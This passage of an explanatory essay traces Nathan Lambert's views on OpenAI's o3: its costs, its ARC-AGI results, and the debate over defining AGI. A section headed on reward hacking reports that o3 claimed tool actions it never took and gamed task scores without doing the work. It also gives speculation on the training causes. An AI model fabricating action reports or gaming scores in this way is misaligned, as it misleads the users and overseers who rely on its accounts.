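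Copies also appeared quickly. In September 2024, when he still believed o1 used search, Lambert expected an open version to be harder to build than an open version of ChatGPT. He did not predict in his o3 post when one would appear, but a single model trained with RL is easier to copy than a system that uses search. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after the o3 preview. In ARC Prize's tests, R1 scored 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1 without search, against 20.5% for o1 at its low setting. Epoch AI estimated that R1's RL cost about $1 million, around a fifth of the cost of pretraining its base model.

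DeepSeek also published R1-Zero, which it had trained with RL alone, without first giving it worked examples of reasoning. It scored 14%, almost as well as R1. This supports Lambert's explanation of how such reasoning can arise. Chollet had claimed in December that the o-series depended on chains of thought written and labelled by people. R1-Zero is evidence that reasoning models don't need these in general, though it doesn't show how OpenAI trained o3. R1 matched o1 but not o3-preview, and ARC Prize called it only "nearly" open because DeepSeek had not published everything needed to rebuild it from scratch. Still, it had many successors, and in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026* (2026), Lambert credited DeepSeek with starting a movement among Chinese companies to release strong open models.

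Lambert predicted that intelligence like o3's would be "effectively free" within a few years, meaning it would cost less to run than a company could earn from the user's advertising data. Prices soon moved in that direction. In May, Willison (2025) noted that o1-pro cost 15 times as much as o3, which puts o3's output at $40 per million tokens. OpenAI cut that price to $8 in June.

At the released o3's new price of $8 per million tokens, o3-preview's six-sample run would have cost about $2.70 per puzzle, less than the roughly $5 that ARC Prize had paid people to solve one. The 1,024-sample run would still have cost more than $450 per puzzle.

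Lambert expected o3-mini to matter more than o3 to most people because it beat o1 at a much lower cost. It did bring reasoning models to ChatGPT's free users, but Chollet and colleagues cite a figure from Altman that only about 7% of those users had tried ChatGPT's "thinking" mode. That figure covers reasoning models in general, so it doesn't show whether o3-mini had more influence than o3, but it does suggest that ordinary users took up reasoning models more slowly than Lambert's post implied.

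Researchers took up reasoning models faster, as Lambert had expected. In the podcast, he said he often ran five queries at once on OpenAI's most expensive model, each looking for a particular paper or checking an equation, and he traced his reliance on reasoning models for such work to o3. He is only one researcher, and an enthusiast. His forecast of a dramatic speed-up in AI research was too strong for o3 itself. OpenAI concluded before the April release that o3 did not reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, one of the risks it tracks. Later models have gone much further than o3.

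### Tool use, invented actions and reward hacking

When OpenAI released o3, Lambert found that the company had made one important change to the recipe by using RL to teach the model when and how to use tools such as web search, in addition to solving problems with checkable answers. In his April 2025 post for Interconnects, he described asking o3 for an old animation of a racing boat that AI researchers often use as an example. It found the exact file, which had taken him at least 15 minutes to find by hand a few weeks earlier.

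The animation shows a program that learned to collect points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. Lambert's post was about this kind of failure, which he called over-optimization. It happens when training is powerful enough to exploit flaws in the reward or the training environment. In older RL research, it had produced a simulated cheetah that cartwheeled instead of running, and in RLHF it could make a language model repeat gibberish. The released o3 was different because it behaved strangely but was also very capable.

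Lambert cited tests of o3 by two research organisations. Transluce found that o3's answers included claims of actions it had not taken. METR found that o3 could work independently for longer than any other model, but also tended to "hack" its scores by getting credit without doing the task as intended. Lambert suggested that the invented actions might have come from training software that sometimes rewarded fake tool calls as if they were real, which would teach the model to produce more of them. He also suspected that OpenAI had used language models to grade some of the training, which would have provided more training material but less reliable scores. He had no inside knowledge of the training, so both explanations were guesses.

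His December post had presented more RL as a way to get better models, but had not discussed what might go wrong when the rewards were flawed. In April he was still very optimistic about RL, but he wrote that o3 worked for him only about 60% to 70% of the time, compared with about 95% for o1 pro. He expected o3 pro to close that gap, perhaps with "some sort of shallow search or refinement". He also thought developers could reduce the invented actions, because the software a model works in can record whether an action took place, and training can then penalise false claims.

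## Did Lambert think o3 meant that AGI had arrived?

Nathan Lambert probably did not think o3 marked the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition, because he had written eight months before his post on o3 that AGI already existed. In the post, he does not say whether o3 was AGI, and he uses the term only in the name of the ARC-AGI benchmark and its prize.

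In Interconnects, Lambert wrote that o3 had effectively solved ARC-AGI, by which he meant that it had reached the 85% accuracy the prize required. He did not conclude that o3 had "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", roughly the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. A reader could still take the post for a claim about AGI, because it quotes that phrase from the 2019 paper in which François Chollet introduced the puzzles as a measure of such intelligence. Lambert was struck by how quickly the benchmark had been solved, because in June people had still expected the puzzles to be extremely hard for AI.

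Lambert ended his discussion of o3 on a note of humility, with a puzzle he called very easy that the model had failed. "We clearly have a ways to go," he wrote, before telling readers that they would be using such models extensively sooner than most people expected. He did not say what the goal was. He may have meant AGI, which would make the remark a denial that o3 had reached it, but he could just as well have meant a model that people could trust with easy tasks.

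### Lambert's own definition

In April 2024, in Interconnects' *AGI is what you want it to be*, Lambert defined AGI as "an AI system that is generally useful". He took the term literally, so a system did not have to act on its own, teach itself or have a body to qualify. He was willing to call GPT-4 AGI. Since he believed AGI had already arrived, he compared the debate over its timing to a religion.

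Lambert argued that people chose definitions of AGI to suit their aims. OpenAI defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which he thought was convenient for the company. A lot of money depended on the definition at the time, because if OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology would not cover the new system. Lambert expected that a judge or jury would eventually have to settle what AGI meant. He found it silly that Microsoft's own researchers had described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete form of AGI, since their employer stood to lose if others agreed.

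The trouble with "generally useful" is that it sets no minimum. A web browser is useful for a great many things, and nobody calls it AGI. Lambert also considered four stricter tests in the same post, and his comments on them suggest that he wanted more from the word than his definition required:

- The computer scientist Nils Nilsson's test requires a machine to do an economically important job at least as well as people do. Lambert thought AI had almost passed, on the grounds that ChatGPT was already doing most of the work on sites where people earn money for small online tasks. But those workers were still choosing the tasks and submitting the answers.
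- The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed that an AI should direct a robot to assemble flat-pack furniture, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak that a machine should make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Lambert set both aside as tests of robotics.
- Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million. Lambert called this probably the best definition of the four because the result would be clear and the goal was ambitious.

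Lambert counted GPT-4 as AGI, though he did not suggest that it could pass Suleyman's test. He seems to have had a literal standard for what the words "artificial general intelligence" mean and a harder one for what would be worth testing. o3 could not mark the arrival of AGI by the literal standard, because GPT-4 had already met it, and OpenAI's December scores give little evidence of whether o3 met the harder one.

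| Definition of AGI | Who proposed it | What o3's December 2024 scores showed |
|---|---|---|
| A system that is generally useful | Lambert | Nothing new, because GPT-4 already qualified |
| Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Little, because the tests covered short problems and not whole jobs |
| A system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million | Suleyman | Nothing, because the tests did not involve running a business |
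| A system for which nobody can devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI | Chollet | That o3 fell short, because it failed some easy puzzles |

The April 2024 post also shows how much o3 changed Lambert's mind about reinforcement learning (RL). He had written that RL's methods were largely out of style, although its ideas still shaped how people imagined AGI. Many RL researchers pictured an intelligent system as one that acts in the world and learns from the results. By December he was writing that RL had returned to the centre of AI. This was a view about how to build better models, so it gave him no reason to change his definition of AGI, which depended only on what a model was useful for.

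### Agreeing with Tyler Cowen

Lambert came closest to calling o3 AGI after OpenAI released it in April 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen had written in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), "I think it is AGI, seriously." He suggested that readers ask o3 lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks and said he knew AGI when he saw it.

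Lambert linked to Cowen's post later that month in a list of o3 reviews. In Interconnects, he called the post "AGI snark" and added in brackets that he agreed. He did not say whether he agreed that o3 was AGI or just shared Cowen's impatience with people who kept asking for more. Either would fit what he had written a year earlier. If GPT-4 was AGI, then the more capable o3 was too, but 16 April was not the day AGI arrived. Lambert was also talking about the released o3, which he had used, so his aside can't show what he thought in December about o3-preview, a different model that he had never tried.

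In the same post, he described the new reasoning models as "spiky". Some exchanges amazed him, but the models also failed at ordinary things that GPT-4 could do years earlier. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, held a similar view in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted. Mollick said he did not know whether o3 was AGI, because the term is hard to define, but he thought "Jagged AGI" was a credible description. He meant that o3 was better than people at enough things to change how they work, but so unreliable that people often needed expertise to know when to trust it.

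Cowen soon made a similar concession. New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) quotes his follow-up, in which he wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics. He accepted that simple questions could trick it, and he did not mind if others refused to call it AGI. This position is easier to defend than his first post, but in taking it he gave up most of the argument about AGI and kept only the claim that o3 could answer most questions better than most people.

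Cowen and Lambert could be relaxed about the label partly because neither expected AGI to transform the world quickly. Cowen wrote that people would take a long time to learn to use it properly and that he did not expect share prices to move much. Lambert had argued in 2024 that shortages of electricity and specialist data would limit how fast AI could spread. Declaring that AGI has arrived is a much more serious claim for someone who expects it to set off an explosion of further progress.

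Lambert addressed that expectation in "Lossy self-improvement", a March 2026 essay in *Interconnects*. He called current models general and useful, close to the wording of his old definition, and said they were already good enough for plenty of valuable office work. He expected them to become central to building their successors, but thought friction would keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

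He gave two main technical reasons. AI agents are good at improving a single measurable number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many goals. Adding more agents also brings diminishing gains, because they tend to propose similar solutions and still depend on a few people's judgement and on time to run experiments. He compared this to Amdahl's law in computer design, under which extra processors speed up only the parts of a job that can run at the same time. If half of a research project has to happen in sequence, even unlimited agents can make the whole project at most twice as fast.

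### Chollet's case that o3 was not AGI

Chollet thought o3 was a breakthrough but said it was not AGI. Writing for ARC Prize, he credited o3 with adapting to tasks it had never encountered, which he believed earlier language models could not do. He did not think giving GPT-4 more computation could have produced the same scores. But he had said many times that passing ARC-AGI would not prove that a system was AGI. He also pointed out that o3 still failed some very easy tasks, which he took as a sign that it differed fundamentally from human intelligence.

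Even with 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, o3-preview failed about 34 of the 400 public ones. A typical person would fail about 144, given the human average of 64% on that set. Chollet's argument therefore has to rest on which puzzles o3 missed rather than how many, since ARC Prize described the unsolved ones as straightforward for people. A person who can solve hard puzzles can usually solve easy ones too, whereas o3 solved hundreds of puzzles but failed some that looked simple.

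One reply is that o3 had to work from digits instead of pictures. Most people would struggle to spot a diagonal line or a hole in a shape from digits alone, so some of o3's failures may have come from the format rather than from faulty reasoning. Even so, o3 would not be AGI on Chollet's view, because people can take in a simple picture at a glance and o3-preview could not accept pictures.

Cowen's position suggests a more basic objection, that a general intelligence might make different mistakes from people and still outperform them on the whole. Chollet and Cowen could agree on all of o3's results and still disagree about AGI. Chollet cares most about a system's weakest areas, because he thinks a system that fails where any ordinary person succeeds is missing something general. Cowen was more interested in the average across many subjects.

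Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, criticised how Cowen had reached his verdict. He called the argument "half-assed" and complained that Cowen rarely mentioned prominent sceptics such as Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers who created the ConceptARC puzzles. He also brought up a Francis Bacon quotation that Cowen had once posted, which ChatGPT had made up. This was partly a personal attack, but the example is relevant to Cowen's method, because someone who judges a model by asking it questions can mistake a fluent answer for a correct one. The released o3 sometimes produced accounts of actions it had not taken.

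The best evidence for Mitchell's side came later, from the ConceptARC study, in which the released o3 often gave a correct grid but stated a rule that missed the intended idea. Cowen could answer that people often can't explain how they solve a problem either. Still, a model's correct answers in conversation may also come without a grasp of the intended idea.

#### A test for when AGI has arrived

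Chollet also wrote that AGI would be here once it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A company can't meet this standard by training a model for one benchmark, because researchers can always write another. But nobody can directly observe that creating such tasks is impossible, because researchers who run out of them may not have thought of the remaining ones yet.

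Chollet predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with puzzles that often combine several rules or use shapes as symbols. When it tested the released o3 the next month, the model scored 1.9% at its low reasoning setting and 2.9% at medium, or roughly two to four of the 120 puzzles. At the high setting, o3 answered only 15 puzzles and got about one right. The released model had less computation available than o3-preview, so these results don't exactly test Chollet's prediction, but scores so far below 30% make it unlikely that he underestimated o3.

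*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the result a "conclusive disconfirmation" of Cowen's claim, but also said that a high score would not have shown that o3 was AGI. The post compared the benchmark to the word game hangman, where failure shows that a model is far from AGI but success doesn't show that it is close. This reasoning is sound if AGI has to be able to do everything an ordinary person can, because a single failure then rules it out. Cowen was not using the word that way, and he had already accepted that o3 failed at some simple things. The score shows that o3 was not AGI in Chollet's sense, but it doesn't settle which definition to use.

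Since then, AI has caught up with people on ARC-AGI-2 and, in one setup, on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it had to rely on its own written notes between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning and compressed long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the higher score to this software, which clearly mattered a great deal. But even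 62.7% was far above the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 scored in July. People also remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so the higher score may be the fairer comparison with them. In the higher-scoring setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at Astra's launch, "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He also acknowledged that people had their own definitions of a "blurry" idea, much as Lambert had argued in 2024, in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. ARC Prize called Astra a major advance but declined to call it AGI, because ARC-AGI-3's games have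 fixed rules and goals and the real world is far more open-ended. It also said that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra still reached only 70.3% in that setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the organisation's December results. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. If most people also find this hard, a model could fail the new test and still be AGI by the standard Chollet set in 2024, which concerned only tasks that are easy for people.
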